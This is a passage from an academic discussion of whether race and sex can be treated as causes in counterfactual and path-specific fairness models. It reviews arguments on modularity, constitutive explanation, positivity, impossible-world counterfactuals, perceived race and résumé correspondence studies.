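The philosopher James Woodward, known for an account of causation based on interventions, takes a milder position than Holland in *Race as a Cause* (2026). He suggests that causal claims about a property are often unclear and need restating when nobody can say how to manipulate it. He would replace claims that race causes low income with claims about the particular racialised mechanisms that produce the disadvantage. This keeps the most persuasive part of Holland's argument without requiring that race be a necessary property of anyone. It would also change the fairness test considerably, because an analyst might ask what the applicant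 would have scored without segregated housing and would no longer need a variable A for her race as a whole.

### Whether she would be the same person

Holland's remark that a changed unit is no longer the same unit raises a separate worry. Even if the analyst specifies exactly what it means for the applicant to have been born white, the person described might not be the applicant. Some philosophers hold that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm. If race depends on ancestry, the applicant could have been white only with different ancestors, which on this view she could not have had.

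Bernstein's *Social Dependence* examines what follows for everyday statements about belonging to another social group, such as a driver's remark that a police stop would have scared him more had he been Black. Philosophers including David Lewis and Timothy Williamson hold that any statement with an impossible "if" clause is trivially true. If they are right and the applicant could not have been white, then "had she been white, she would have got the loan" and "had she been white, the lender would have refused her" are both true, and we can learn nothing about the lender from either.

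Bernstein thinks this gets ordinary reasoning wrong. She compares two claims about a Black driver: if the driver had not been Black, the police would not have pulled her over; and if the driver had not been Black, the tulips near Lakeshore Drive would have bloomed more quickly. The first seems true and the second seems false, even if the driver could not have been anything but Black. To account for this, Bernstein evaluates such claims using *impossible worlds*, which represent ways things could not have been. She argues that some of these are closer to reality than many possible worlds. A world in which Donald Trump is a woman seems closer to ours than one in which Prince William won the 2016 presidential election, even if Trump is essentially a man.

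Bernstein also suggests that a trait such as gender may be essential to some people and not to others. The same counterfactual supposition would then be possible for one person and impossible for another. On her approach, a woman can ask whether she would have studied engineering had she not been a woman without first finding out whether her gender is essential to her. Bernstein also argues that social categories are themselves causes, since changing them in such counterfactual claims changes the outcome.

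Her case rests largely on judgements about examples, and she leaves the rules for measuring closeness to future work. A follower of Lewis could reply that people take the claim about the police to be about something possible, such as the officer perceiving the driver as white. Even if this dispute is left unsettled, the identity problem looks less serious for fairness models than the ambiguity problem, because a structural causal model yields a prediction from its equations and the background factors U whether or not the person it describes is strictly the same one.

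The analyst does have to decide which facts about the applicant carry over to the counterfactual. Bernstein discusses the example of Barack Obama, whom people often called "articulate" during the 2008 campaign. To work out whether they would have done so had he not been Black, Bernstein thinks it is not enough to imagine the same man with lighter skin; the relevant alternative also has a different name, a different way of presenting himself and no political roots on the South Side of Chicago. For each of these traits, an analyst must decide whether it belongs to U or is an effect of A, which again depends on what change she has in mind.

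### Sex at conception

Sex seems to fare better than race on some of these points. A child's sex normally depends on whether the sperm carried an X or a Y chromosome, which is nearly random where parents do not select for sex. Girls and boys are therefore born, on average, to similar parents with similar incomes in similar neighbourhoods, so comparing everyone born female with everyone born male comes close to a randomised experiment. The measured difference includes the effects of how other people later treated them because of their sex. The comparison is less like an experiment if it covers only people who applied for a job or a university place, because sex may have influenced who applied.

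A child's race is determined by her parents' ancestry, not by chance, and her parents also determine the wealth and neighborhood she is born into. Black and white newborns therefore differ in their circumstances, so simply comparing their outcomes cannot separate the effect of a child's own race from the effect of her family's position.

Marcellesi uses a thought experiment to try to show that race could be randomly assigned. He treats race as a function of biological and environmental factors, and imagines researchers who assign both at random to embryos 30 days after conception. They would use genetic engineering to change the biological factors and swap embryos between mothers to change the environmental ones. He concedes that the experiment fails if race depends on who a person's biological parents are, because engineering an embryo does not change its ancestry. It therefore also fails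 on thin accounts of race that include ancestry.

Sex is assigned roughly at random at conception, which helps researchers estimate its average effects but helps less with counterfactual fairness. If a girl's parents had conceived a boy instead, he would have come from a different sperm, so anyone who thinks that a person's origins are essential to their identity will deny that he would have been the same person. This hardly matters for an average, because researchers can treat the pregnancy as the unit and compare the children it might have produced. Counterfactual fairness concerns the prediction for one applicant, and even perfectly random assignment could not show how her score as a woman relates to the score she would have had as a man.

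A change could also take place at times other than conception. If a committee marks down an application because it bears a woman's name, the relevant change comes decades later. And if gender is a social position, as Haslanger proposes, a chromosome at most helps explain how someone came to occupy it.

### Positivity and causal agnosticism

Tolbert separates whether race is a cause from whether researchers have good grounds for thinking so. He addresses only the second question and recommends *causal agnosticism*, or suspending judgement. He argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on a causal hypothesis if it has many unmeasured confounders, factors that could account for the link between the supposed cause and the outcome. He then argues that every hypothesis that race causes some outcome has many such confounders, pointing to failures of positivity and to ambiguous variables.

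*Positivity* requires every value of the supposed cause to occur alongside every combination of the traits that the analyst adjusts for. With X for those traits, the condition is:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every a, and for every x that occurs in the population

Suppose a lender's files contain 400 white and 100 Black applicants with little inherited wealth, and 100 white but no Black applicants with a lot of it. The analyst can compare approval rates among the less wealthy, but any rate she gives for wealthy Black applicants comes from her equations alone. Such applicants may be missing because the sample is small or because society has made the combination impossible. Tolbert's examples of extreme discrimination include India's caste system and the American South under slavery. He acknowledges exceptions to the pattern in the United States today, such as affluent Black neighbourhoods and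 poor white ones, though these may be sparse in a given area.

Tolbert argues that this creates a dilemma for Haslanger's account of race. The more completely a society subordinates a group, the fewer of the group's members hold privileged positions, and the less overlap remains for measuring the effects of race. Those who think racialisation is powerful therefore have less evidence about its effects, but playing down its power to make measurement easier undermines the claim that it creates races. He adds that reducing inequality would make causal inference easier, which he counts as a further reason for reparations.

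The dilemma looks overstated. Statistical comparisons fail without overlap, but historians can still trace how a law excluded people from owning property.

Tolbert also considers an objection he credits to Daniel Malinsky, which is that positivity concerns the traits an analyst must adjust for, and these should come before the cause. Wealth and neighbourhood come after race, so a good study of race's total effect would not adjust for them. Age and gender might need adjustment, but every racial group contains people of all ages and genders. Tolbert replies that wealth and status also help form and maintain race, so causation runs in both directions.

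This reply seems to shift between groups and individuals. A group's poverty may help explain why a society treats it as a race, but that does not mean one woman's income determines her race. Malinsky's objection therefore largely succeeds for total effects, but not for path-specific fairness, because direct and indirect effects require comparisons within levels of the mediator. Only 25 women applied to Berkeley's department B. If they had applied elsewhere, the records would contain no admission rate for women in department B, and nobody could have calculated the indirect effect, which applies women's admission rates to the departments men chose.

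Tolbert's argument about ambiguity starts from total cholesterol, the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. Higher LDL raises the risk of heart disease and higher HDL lowers it, so setting the total to a given value has no definite effect until someone specifies the mix. Tolbert thinks race is similarly ambiguous if it consists of many components. The category "Black" in American income data covers recent Nigerian immigrants, whom immigration policy may have selected for education, and descendants of enslaved people, whose families faced generations of exclusion from property. Changing a white applicant's entry to "Black" does not specify which of these histories she would have.

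Pearl's defence of obesity as a cause does little to support treating race as one. He acknowledges that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" produces a range of results unless the analyst adds assumptions, and do(race = Black) looks like the same kind of instruction.

These are good reasons to be cautious about particular estimates, but they do not show that we should be agnostic about race's effect on every outcome. Overlap varies from one data set to another, and an analyst can sometimes describe a change precisely enough to study it. A missing combination of traits is also not an unmeasured confounder in the usual sense, so Tolbert's examples do not quite establish his premise about race as he words it.

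### What constructivists object to

The constructivists who criticise causal models of discrimination mostly do not rely on Holland's claim that a cause must be manipulable. Tolbert places Hu and Kohler-Hausmann with the Glymours, among those who think race is a cause in some sense that does not require manipulation. Experiments that change the name on a CV avoid the practical limits on changing someone's race, but these critics do not think such experiments answer their complaint.

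Some critics object to the assumption that researchers know what race is before they measure its effects. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) compares two diagrams of race and wages. One treats the structure of the labour market as a background condition, while the other includes a worker's position in a segmented labour market as a separate factor. According to the essay, neither empirical nor causal facts settle how to treat that factor.

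In the talk *Racial difference and difference-making*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2026) observes that most scholars now define race partly by the social differences it is supposed to explain. She describes a tension between this definition and the leading accounts of causation, in which a cause makes a difference when other conditions are equal. Even an experimenter with the powers that Pearl gives to nature would have to decide which differences between Black and white people are part of the change in race and which are conditions to hold constant.

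## The objection that a category's traits are parts of it, not its effects

The tension that Hu describes goes back to an argument about race by the legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann. Her *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) criticises the common view that discrimination is the effect of a person's race on a decision when everything else about the person stays the same. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up, and a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral, credit or identification. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that the shopkeeper discriminates, but she denies that the sketch, or any experiment like it, isolates the effect of race alone, because she thinks no such effect exists.

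Suppose a researcher gives a Black and a white job applicant the same high-school diploma. Segregation and state neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may not treat the two diplomas as equal. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school, but that might lead the employer to make other assumptions about him. Each correction removes another consequence of race. Kohler-Hausmann argues that once all of them are gone, only outward signs such as skin colour remain, and that an employer who disliked only those signs would resemble one who disliked freckles.

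In their 2020 paper on fair machine learning, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann used this objection to criticize causal diagrams, with sex as their main example.

### What modularity requires

Their criticism concerns *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can intervene on each variable separately, without altering the others except through their causal links. Take a structural causal model in which each variable Vᵢ has an equation Vᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for its direct causes. The model is modular if, for every set of variables S and every combination of values s, the intervention do(S = s) describes a coherent situation in which:

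- the variables in S have the values s;
- every other variable Vⱼ still follows its original equation, Vⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Uⱼ);
- the background factors U have the same distribution as before.

Colours give a simple case of failure, which Mossé and colleagues use. Imagine a bird that pecks at anything red, and a modeller who draws an arrow from an object's colour (red or blue) to its shade (crimson, scarlet or cyan), and arrows from both to pecking, P. The direct effect of colour, with the shade held at crimson, would be:

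E[P | do(colour = red, shade = crimson)] − E[P | do(colour = blue, shade = crimson)]

Crimson is a shade of red, so nothing can be both blue and crimson. The second term is therefore undefined, and better equipment would not change that.

In the Berkeley diagram, with A for gender, D for department and Y for the decision, the equations are D = f(A, U_D) and Y = g(A, D, U_Y). The controlled direct effect for mathematics compares do(A = man, D = maths) with do(A = woman, D = maths), so the analyst must be able to set gender and department separately. The natural direct effect uses Y(man, D(woman)), which puts "woman" into f and "man" into g. Both calculations also assume that g stays the same when the analyst overrides f. If committees would judge applicants differently once the analyst had changed who applied where, the result would not describe Berkeley's actual committees.

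Counterfactual fairness lets the mediators change, but it also relies on modularity. When the analyst changes the mortgage applicant's race, she keeps U_N, the other influences on the applicant's neighbourhood, the same, as if they were separate from race. If neighbourhood is part of race, this is like asking which shade of blue a crimson object would have been if it had been blue.

### The argument in steps

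The argument runs as follows:

1. A causal model can separate the effect of a variable from the effects of its mediators only if the model is modular.
2. Race and sex are social categories, and many of the traits that diagrams show as their effects are parts of what these categories are.
3. Nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts.
4. So a diagram that contains both the category and those traits is not modular.
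5. So an analyst cannot use it to separate the category's direct effect from its indirect effects.

Mossé and colleagues restate the argument with a broader conclusion, that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination at all. The five steps support only the narrower conclusion that causal arrows cannot join a category to its own parts in the same diagram.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to explain steps 2 and 3. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass. If the diagram is modular, an analyst can send every Catholic to a Saturday synagogue service instead, while "Catholic" keeps its meaning and all its other effects. But a religion whose members all did this would no longer be Catholicism as we know it. Mass, the sacraments and belief in the resurrection make Catholicism what it is, so they are not effects of a category that existed before them.

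A defender of causal models could reply that modularity is only a device for calculation. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that the equations for gas flow in a carburettor are so intertwined that nobody can change one alone. Pearl answered that a modeller can change a mechanism on paper without a tool to change it in the workshop. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that this works only if the object survives the change. Removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties. This seems right for water, and for colours and shades. Whether race and neighbourhood are related in the same way depends on step 2.

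If the argument succeeds, it also affects discrimination law. Plečko and Bareinboim matched the direct effect to disparate treatment and counted indirect effects under disparate impact. Kohler-Hausmann thinks this legal distinction cannot rest on separating race from its correlates, because some of those supposed correlates are part of race. Her example is a federal judge's 2015 ruling that the US Justice Department had failed to show that a North Carolina sheriff's office discriminated against Latino drivers. The judge objected that a statistician who analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms had not adjusted for factors such as how drivers behaved towards the police. Kohler-Hausmann argues that choosing what to adjust for already involves deciding what race is and which grounds for a decision are fair.

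### From sex to department choice

An arrow from sex to department choice implies that sex is separate from the pattern of who studies what. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. More men than women apply to mathematics, society encourages boys more than girls to see it as a career, and people on committees associate it with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call mathematics "a male-y thing" and regard such associations as part of what sex is as a social status.

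An analyst could remove the associations between sex and other traits one at a time, first supposing that women and men apply to each department in the same proportions, then that they have the same career objectives, and finally that they have the same upbringing. "Sex" would then refer only to bodily features from which nobody could infer anything about a person's interests or prospects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this remnant to attached earlobes. A committee member might reject applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be unfair, but not the kind of discrimination that worries us about sex, because earlobes do not affect the rest of a person's life. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, there would be a reason to protect them, and the category would mean more than the shape of an ear. On this view, the direct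 effect of sex on admission matters morally because of the social patterns that the calculation sets aside as indirect effects.

The earlobe example explains why some traits deserve protection, but it does not show that the reasons for protecting a trait are part of the trait. A government may protect a bird species because hunters have nearly wiped it out, but that history is not part of what makes a bird a member of the species. A modeller can therefore accept everything Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say about earlobes and still treat the steering as an effect.

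Some of the changes they describe can also occur without a constitutive relation. Suppose a mathematics committee marks women down by 10 − 20p points, where p is the share of its applicants who are women. If p = 0.2, each woman loses 6 points. An analyst who models the penalty as a constant 6 will be wrong if half the applicants are women, because the penalty would then be zero. But she can correct this by adding p to the model. Mossé and colleagues likewise distinguish modularity from the requirement that a variable's equation should not depend on how other variables are distributed.

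The scale of the change also matters. If one more woman applies to mathematics, p hardly changes, and she still loses about 6 points. The indirect effect at Berkeley depends on a much larger change. If women had applied in the same proportions as men, about 560 women would have applied to department A instead of 108, and the calculation assumes the department would still have admitted 82% of them.

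Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to imagining a world in which men and women apply to mathematics at the same rate. The natural direct effect does not require such a world, because it keeps every applicant in the department they applied to. The controlled direct effect does require changing who applies where, if one imagines sending everyone to the same department.

### Constitutive diagrams

Kohler-Hausmann's alternative to causal explanation is *constitutive explanation*, which accounts for how a thing behaves by what it consists of. A wine glass breaks when a spoon hits it because the glass is fragile, and its fragility consists in its molecular structure. When a white driver says that the police let her off a speeding ticket because she is white, Kohler-Hausmann takes her to be referring to what being white consists of in the United States, including a presumption that one is not a criminal.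 Constitutive explanations also support counterfactuals. Diamond and graphite have different properties because the same atoms are arranged differently in each. But changing the arrangement produces a different substance, just as changing the parts of a social category produces a different category.

She defines discrimination as an action or practice that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a category in a morally objectionable way. This makes it a *thick ethical concept*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts such as cowardice that both describe and evaluate. Applying her definition requires an account of what the category consists of and a moral theory of how people should be treated given what the category is. She deliberately supplies neither, calling both "black boxes".

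Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose *constitutive diagrams* for the first of these tasks. Such a diagram of sex would show which practices, beliefs and social patterns make up the category and how they fit together. It would also lead to a different counterfactual question, which is how the meaning of a category would change if some of its parts changed. For example, what would being a woman mean if mathematics were no longer a men's subject?

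Under their approach, an analyst studying the mortgage lender would ask whether scoring people by neighbourhood acts on part of what it is to be Black in a segregated city, and how the meaning of race would change if lenders stopped scoring this way. These questions would replace the question of what score the applicant would have had as a white woman. The analyst would still need a moral theory to judge whether the practice is wrong.

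Carey and Wu list constitutive diagrams as a solution to the problems with causal models, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann only sketch the proposal. They do not draw a constitutive diagram of race or sex, or say what a line between two elements would mean, what evidence could show a diagram to be wrong, or how to use a diagram to judge a particular predictor. They also set aside the question of how to tell which features are constitutive, so two analysts who disagree about whether neighbourhood is part of race would have no agreed way to settle it. These gaps don't weaken the objection to causal diagrams, but they mean that a lender or regulator could not yet use constitutive diagrams instead.

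*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) offers a more formal way to do without modularity, using *backtracking counterfactuals*. The analyst leaves every equation in place, rather than overriding the one for A, and asks which background factors would have had to differ for A to have another value. Kohler-Hausmann had argued that nobody can specify a change in a person's race at a given moment without backtracking, because race has shaped the person's life since birth. With this method, the analyst no longer has to change race while leaving its parts alone, but she still has to decide which background factors would have differed, and that again depends on what a change of race includes.

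### Conditions for using social counterfactuals

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, build on this work without rejecting causal models. They describe three views of race and ask which is compatible with counterfactual fairness. Sceptics think races do not exist, so a counterfactual has no race to change. Constructivists, as Kasirzadeh and Smart describe them, keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and arguably could not vary it apart from that purpose. The remaining view is that race is a biological attribute, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated. Their argument by elimination is incomplete because it omits thin constructivism.

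Kasirzadeh and Smart also raise a problem about how to judge similarity between possible worlds. In their example, a university rejects Nora, a Latina applicant. On Lewis's theory, "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" is true if she is admitted in the most similar worlds where she is not Latina. We could judge similarity by whether Nora attends the same school or by whether her family has the same income, and these choices can give different answers. A causal model uses equations instead of similarity, but a modeller still has to choose the variables and arrows, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that no such choice is neutral.

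Before using a counterfactual about race or gender, they say, designers should answer ten questions:

1. What is the social category?
2. Which account of it have they adopted, and why?
3. Whom did they consult about it?
4. Are they using similar worlds or a causal model, and why?
5. Would the answer change if they used the other method?
6. What counts as similar in this setting, and what do they give up by choosing that standard?
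7. By what criteria do they compare the counterfactual world with ours, and can they justify these criteria socially?
8. What do they lose by turning the category into a variable?
9. How does the category work in this setting, and does that conflict with changing it in a model?
10. Could their account of the category harm efforts against injustice?

Question 9 bears most directly on modularity. Designers who answer that housing is part of race should not draw a causal arrow from race to housing. The other questions mostly require designers to disclose their assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not say which answers would rule a system out. Two lenders could answer all ten questions honestly, adopt different accounts of race and reach opposite verdicts about the mortgage applicant, although she could at least see why they disagreed.

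### The category and its members

Step 2 of the argument can be a claim about a category or about each of its members. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves note the difference, using the example of Clara, a Catholic who rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. Accepting the Pope's authority is not part of what makes Clara a Catholic, even if that authority is part of what Catholicism is.

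Likewise, segregated housing may be part of what race is in the United States even if the mortgage applicant's own address is not part of her race. If she moved to a rich white suburb, she would still be Black. The argument works only if step 2 holds for individuals, because the variables in a fairness model describe individuals. The example of Catholicism supports step 2 mainly for the category.

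Some thick accounts do make the claim about individuals. Taylor's, for example, counts a person's own housing conditions as part of their race. But defenders of thick accounts also say that a single feature is rarely enough to change someone's race. If so, "Black with a house in a rich suburb" is a possible combination, unlike "blue and crimson", and an analyst can change one such trait while keeping race fixed. The problem arises when she changes most of them together, so the objection is stronger against a model that holds income, housing, schooling and culture fixed together than against one with a single mediator.

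Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an analyst can describe people like Clara, but deny that doing so separates the effect of being Catholic from the effect of what Catholicism involves. A lender who rejects a Black applicant from a rich suburb may still be reacting to what "Black" has come to mean in a city where most Black neighbourhoods are poor. This is a good point about interpreting a direct effect, but it does not make the effect meaningless. A match lights only if there is oxygen, yet we still say that striking it caused the flame. Similarly, the direct effect of race can describe how a lender responds to race in a society where race has this meaning. An analyst would be wrong to treat the figure as independent of that meaning, or to use it to predict what lenders would do in a society without segregation.

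### Earlier treatment and later decisions

Because causes come before their effects, a modeller can try to avoid the problem by assigning each variable a time. Let A₁ be the mortgage applicant's race when she starts school, including any social facts that are part of it then. Let N₂ be her neighbourhood as an adult and Y₃ the lender's decision. The path A₁ → N₂ → Y₃ does not connect a whole to one of its parts, because her adult neighbourhood was not yet a fact about her when she started school.

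Mossé and colleagues apply the same reasoning to outcomes. An employer's decision cannot be part of an applicant's race before the employer has made it, even if such decisions help maintain racial hierarchy afterwards.

Giving each variable a date also helps with feedback. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that if an intervention on department choice changed the meaning of sex, the diagram would contain a loop, which this kind of causal diagram does not allow. With dated variables, this year's applications can affect how people think of women and mathematics next year, and those attitudes can affect next year's applications, without any arrow leading back to an earlier time.

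The drawback of dating the variables is that race becomes a series, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and the analyst has to say which of them the fairness test should change. On Taylor's account, the applicant's present neighbourhood is part of her race when the lender decides, so the analyst still cannot cleanly separate the two. If a person's experience is part of her race, as on Mills's list, her past treatment remains part of her race today. Dating the variables therefore separates a person's race from what happens to her later, but not from her history and circumstances when she applies, which make up most of what a scoring model uses.

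### The thin account and its price

A thin constructivist rejects step 2 of the argument and so can keep the arrows in fairness diagrams. Mossé and colleagues object that this does not solve the problem for anyone who holds a thick account.

Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) claims that the thin account also has a drawback. It argues that if race were only a surface trait, an employer who preferred Greg to Jamal when their CVs were identical would merely be irrational, and researchers would have as much reason to compare Katie with Claire. They compare Greg with Jamal because these names are connected to the history that gives us our ideas of whiteness and Blackness.

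This argument works against someone who thinks race is only skin colour, but a thin constructivist can appeal to the same history. She can say that rejecting Jamal is worse than rejecting Claire because it adds to the disadvantages society already attaches to his ancestry. But she cannot get this conclusion from the causal model alone, because the diagrams for earlobes and for race have the same form. She needs history and a moral theory to explain why only one of them represents a serious wrong. Kohler-Hausmann needs these too, so the two accounts are closer on this point than the essay suggests.

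The thin account has a drawback for path-specific fairness, because it classes more of a lender's conduct as indirect. Suppose a lender marks applicants down for having gone to a historically Black university. A thick constructivist can say that the lender is acting on race itself. For a thin constructivist, the university is a mediator, and an analyst may decide that the path through it is fair. To call the path unfair, she needs a reason that does not follow from her definition of race.

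### Whether the case is equally strong for gender and race

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to both sex and race. Mossé and colleagues note that someone who thinks social facts are part of gender might still reject a thick account of race for fear that it makes race too easy to change.

The strength of the objection depends on which mediator is in the diagram. Haslanger's definition of *woman* makes subordination part of the category, so it supports the objection to an arrow from gender to low social status. It gives less support to the objection about department choice, because it does not mention fields of study and a woman can satisfy it whether she chooses mathematics or history. Taylor's account of race mentions housing, which makes the arrow from race to neighbourhood harder to defend than the arrow from sex to department.

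Modellers also have a better fallback for gender than for race. They can use sex at birth as the variable and treat everything gendered that happens afterwards as an effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reply that sex discrimination is not about bodily sex, but the variable has a fairly clear meaning. For race, the corresponding fallback is ancestry and appearance, which are not assigned almost at random, as sex is at conception. The claim that social facts are part of the category is therefore easier to defend for gender, but where it holds, it is a bigger problem for causal models of race.

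## Replacing race with its perception or its signals

An analyst can change the lender's perception of the mortgage applicant's race instead of the race itself. A loan officer may guess the applicant's race from her name, and we can easily imagine the same file with a different name. Greiner and Rubin (2011) used this idea to build a method for studying discrimination in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. Many social scientists now accept this approach as the way to give "the effect of race" a definite meaning.

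### Perceived race as a treatment

Greiner and Rubin keep Holland's framework of potential outcomes. The units are still the people whose cases come up for decision, such as defendants or job applicants, but the treatment is now what the decision-maker perceives. If D stands for perceived race, with b for Black and w for white, the effect on applicant i is:

Yᵢ(D = b) − Yᵢ(D = w)

Greiner (2007), in *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, explains that replacing race with its perception solves two problems. An experimenter can manipulate a perception, so it meets Holland's requirement that a cause be a possible treatment. A perception can also begin after birth, which matters when a statistician decides what to adjust for. Suppose she wants to compare Black and white defendants with similar criminal records. If race acts on people from birth, it may have affected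 their records through the way police treated them, and adjusting for the records would remove part of the effect she wants to measure. If the treatment is instead a prosecutor's perception of race on opening the file, the records came first and she can adjust for them. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says that the outcome of a lawsuit sometimes depends on which variables come before the treatment.

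The method needs a particular decision-maker, such as a jury in a death-penalty case or a firm that a worker has sued. Greiner says it does not work for "the public" or for all American employers together. Nobody could say when so many people first perceived someone's race, or what would have happened if they had all perceived it differently. He accepts that the method therefore cannot estimate the effect of gender on salaries nationwide or of a candidate's race on an election.

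### Résumé studies

The best-known experiments of this kind use job applications. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name typical of white Americans, such as Greg, or of Black Americans, such as Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which adapts their design, reports that the callback rate in the 2004 study was 6.5% for Black-sounding names, about 3.2 percentage points lower than for white-sounding names. The rate for white-sounding names was therefore about 9.7%, or about 50% higher. Mossé and colleagues point out that a better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

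Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), they report that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points.

Names were assigned to the résumés at random, so the two sets of résumés were equally good on average, and the gap in callbacks is an effect of the names. Reading it as an effect of perceived race also requires assuming that employers infer the intended race from the name and that the name doesn't matter for any other reason. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, therefore asks researchers to measure the racial "first stage", his term for the contrast in social identity that decision-makers perceive between two people.

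Suppose that 70% of recruiters who read "Jamal" think the applicant is Black, and that 10% of those who read "Greg" do. Replacing Greg with Jamal then changes the perceived race for 60% of recruiters, provided that no recruiter would think Greg is Black but Jamal is not. If the names matter only through perceived race, a callback gap of 3 points across all recruiters means a gap of 3/0.6 = 5 points among those whose perception changed. But a name may also suggest something about class or age, or a recruiter may dislike the sound of it, and the 5 points would then include those reactions. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) takes this possibility into account.

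### A name as a signal of race

In a simple diagram of hiring, race affects the outcome by two routes. Earlier discrimination may have denied a candidate the chance to gain qualifications, and the employer may also respond to her race directly. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger uses this diagram to criticise Greiner and Rubin. An employer's perception of a candidate's race can explain why he rejects her, but not why she lacks a qualification she might have gained ten years earlier. Replacing race with perceived race therefore leaves an arrow from perceived race to qualifications that makes no sense.

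Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, keeps race in the diagram and adds the signals by which others detect it. The basic pattern is C → S → Y, where C is the category, S the signal and Y the outcome. An ordinary intervention on the name would cut its link to race, and a name that carried no information about race would tell us nothing about racial discrimination. In what Weinberger calls a *signal manipulation*, the experimenter instead gives S the value it would have had if C had been different. Jamal becomes Greg because that is a name he might plausibly have had if he were white. With Q for his qualifications, which stay as they are, the experiment measures:

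E[Y(S(white), Q)] − E[Y(S(Black), Q)]

This is the path-specific effect of race through the employer's information about race, excluding its effect through qualifications. If this were the only route, it would be the total effect.

Weinberger thinks this describes résumé studies better than talk of perceptions does. We can tell that a firm discriminates without knowing how many people sat on its hiring committee or when each of them formed a belief. His account also covers a study of traffic stops in which nobody altered any driver's apparent race. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the racial disparity in stops by day with the disparity at night, assuming that in the dark officers cannot see who is driving. A larger disparity by day would suggest that officers use race when they can see it.

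Weinberger argues that a society can treat race as a status that people have whether or not others detect it correctly. A constructivist might object that race is nothing apart from the signs by which people recognise it, and he responds by comparing race to the authenticity of a painting. An original sells for far more than a nearly identical forgery only because of how a society values art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect of authenticity on price, but a seller could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label doesn't make a painting authentic, even though the importance of authenticity is a social fact.

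The two accounts differ over cases where someone's race is mistaken. If an employer rejects a white candidate because he wrongly believes she is Black, perceived race has affected the outcome, but Weinberger denies that she has suffered discrimination based on race. Mossé and colleagues also doubt that such a case is wrongful racial discrimination. The legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes disagree because they think the wrong lies in acting on racial meanings, whatever the victim's own race. Correspondence studies cannot settle this dispute, because their applicants are fictitious and have no race beyond what employers infer from their names.

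### What a prosecutor reads in a file

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, accept for the sake of argument that discrimination is an effect of perceived race, and ask what a person who perceives race perceives. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her mouth and waves a small stick, and records whether they scream. The woman has a pointed hat and warts in one version, and a flat hat and no warts in the other. The hat probably changes what viewers take the stick to be, so that some see a witch casting a spell with a wand, while others see an ordinary woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The anthropologist might think instead that they all see the same act by two kinds of people.

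They argue that race works in a similar way. In one psychological study they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, people more often classified someone in low-status clothing as Black, so other facts can also change perceived race. Research has found that Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about income and criminal records.

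Their main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone whom the police have arrested. With X for the other facts in the file, the usual definition of the effect of perceived race is:

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

Suppose the file says that the police arrested the person in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. A prosecutor may expect to find a Black arrestee there and be surprised to find a white one. Giving both arrestees the same location therefore makes them alike in one respect and different in another. The same goes for a clean record, which may seem remarkable for a Black arrestee, given how often the police arrest Black people, and unremarkable for a white one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose a different formula:

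E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)]

DX stands for the facts as they apply to a person of a given race. It is written without a comma to mark it as a single treatment, and it does not mean D multiplied by X. They also reject the usual remedy of adding an interaction between race and the other facts, because it implies that each has a meaning of its own before the two combine. They compare this to supposing that people read the word "effect" by reading "e" and letting it interact with "ffect".

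The change in notation matters less for the data than for their interpretation. Imagine an experiment that varies names and locations at random and finds these charging rates:

| Place of arrest | Black-sounding name | White-sounding name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownsville | 40% | 50% | −10 points |
| A mostly white suburb | 55% | 40% | +15 points |

The experiment yields the same four rates whichever formula the researcher prefers. She can report that a Black-sounding name lowers the charging rate in Brownsville and raises it in the suburb. But she cannot tell from the table alone which comparison, if any, is between two people the prosecutor sees as being in the same situation.

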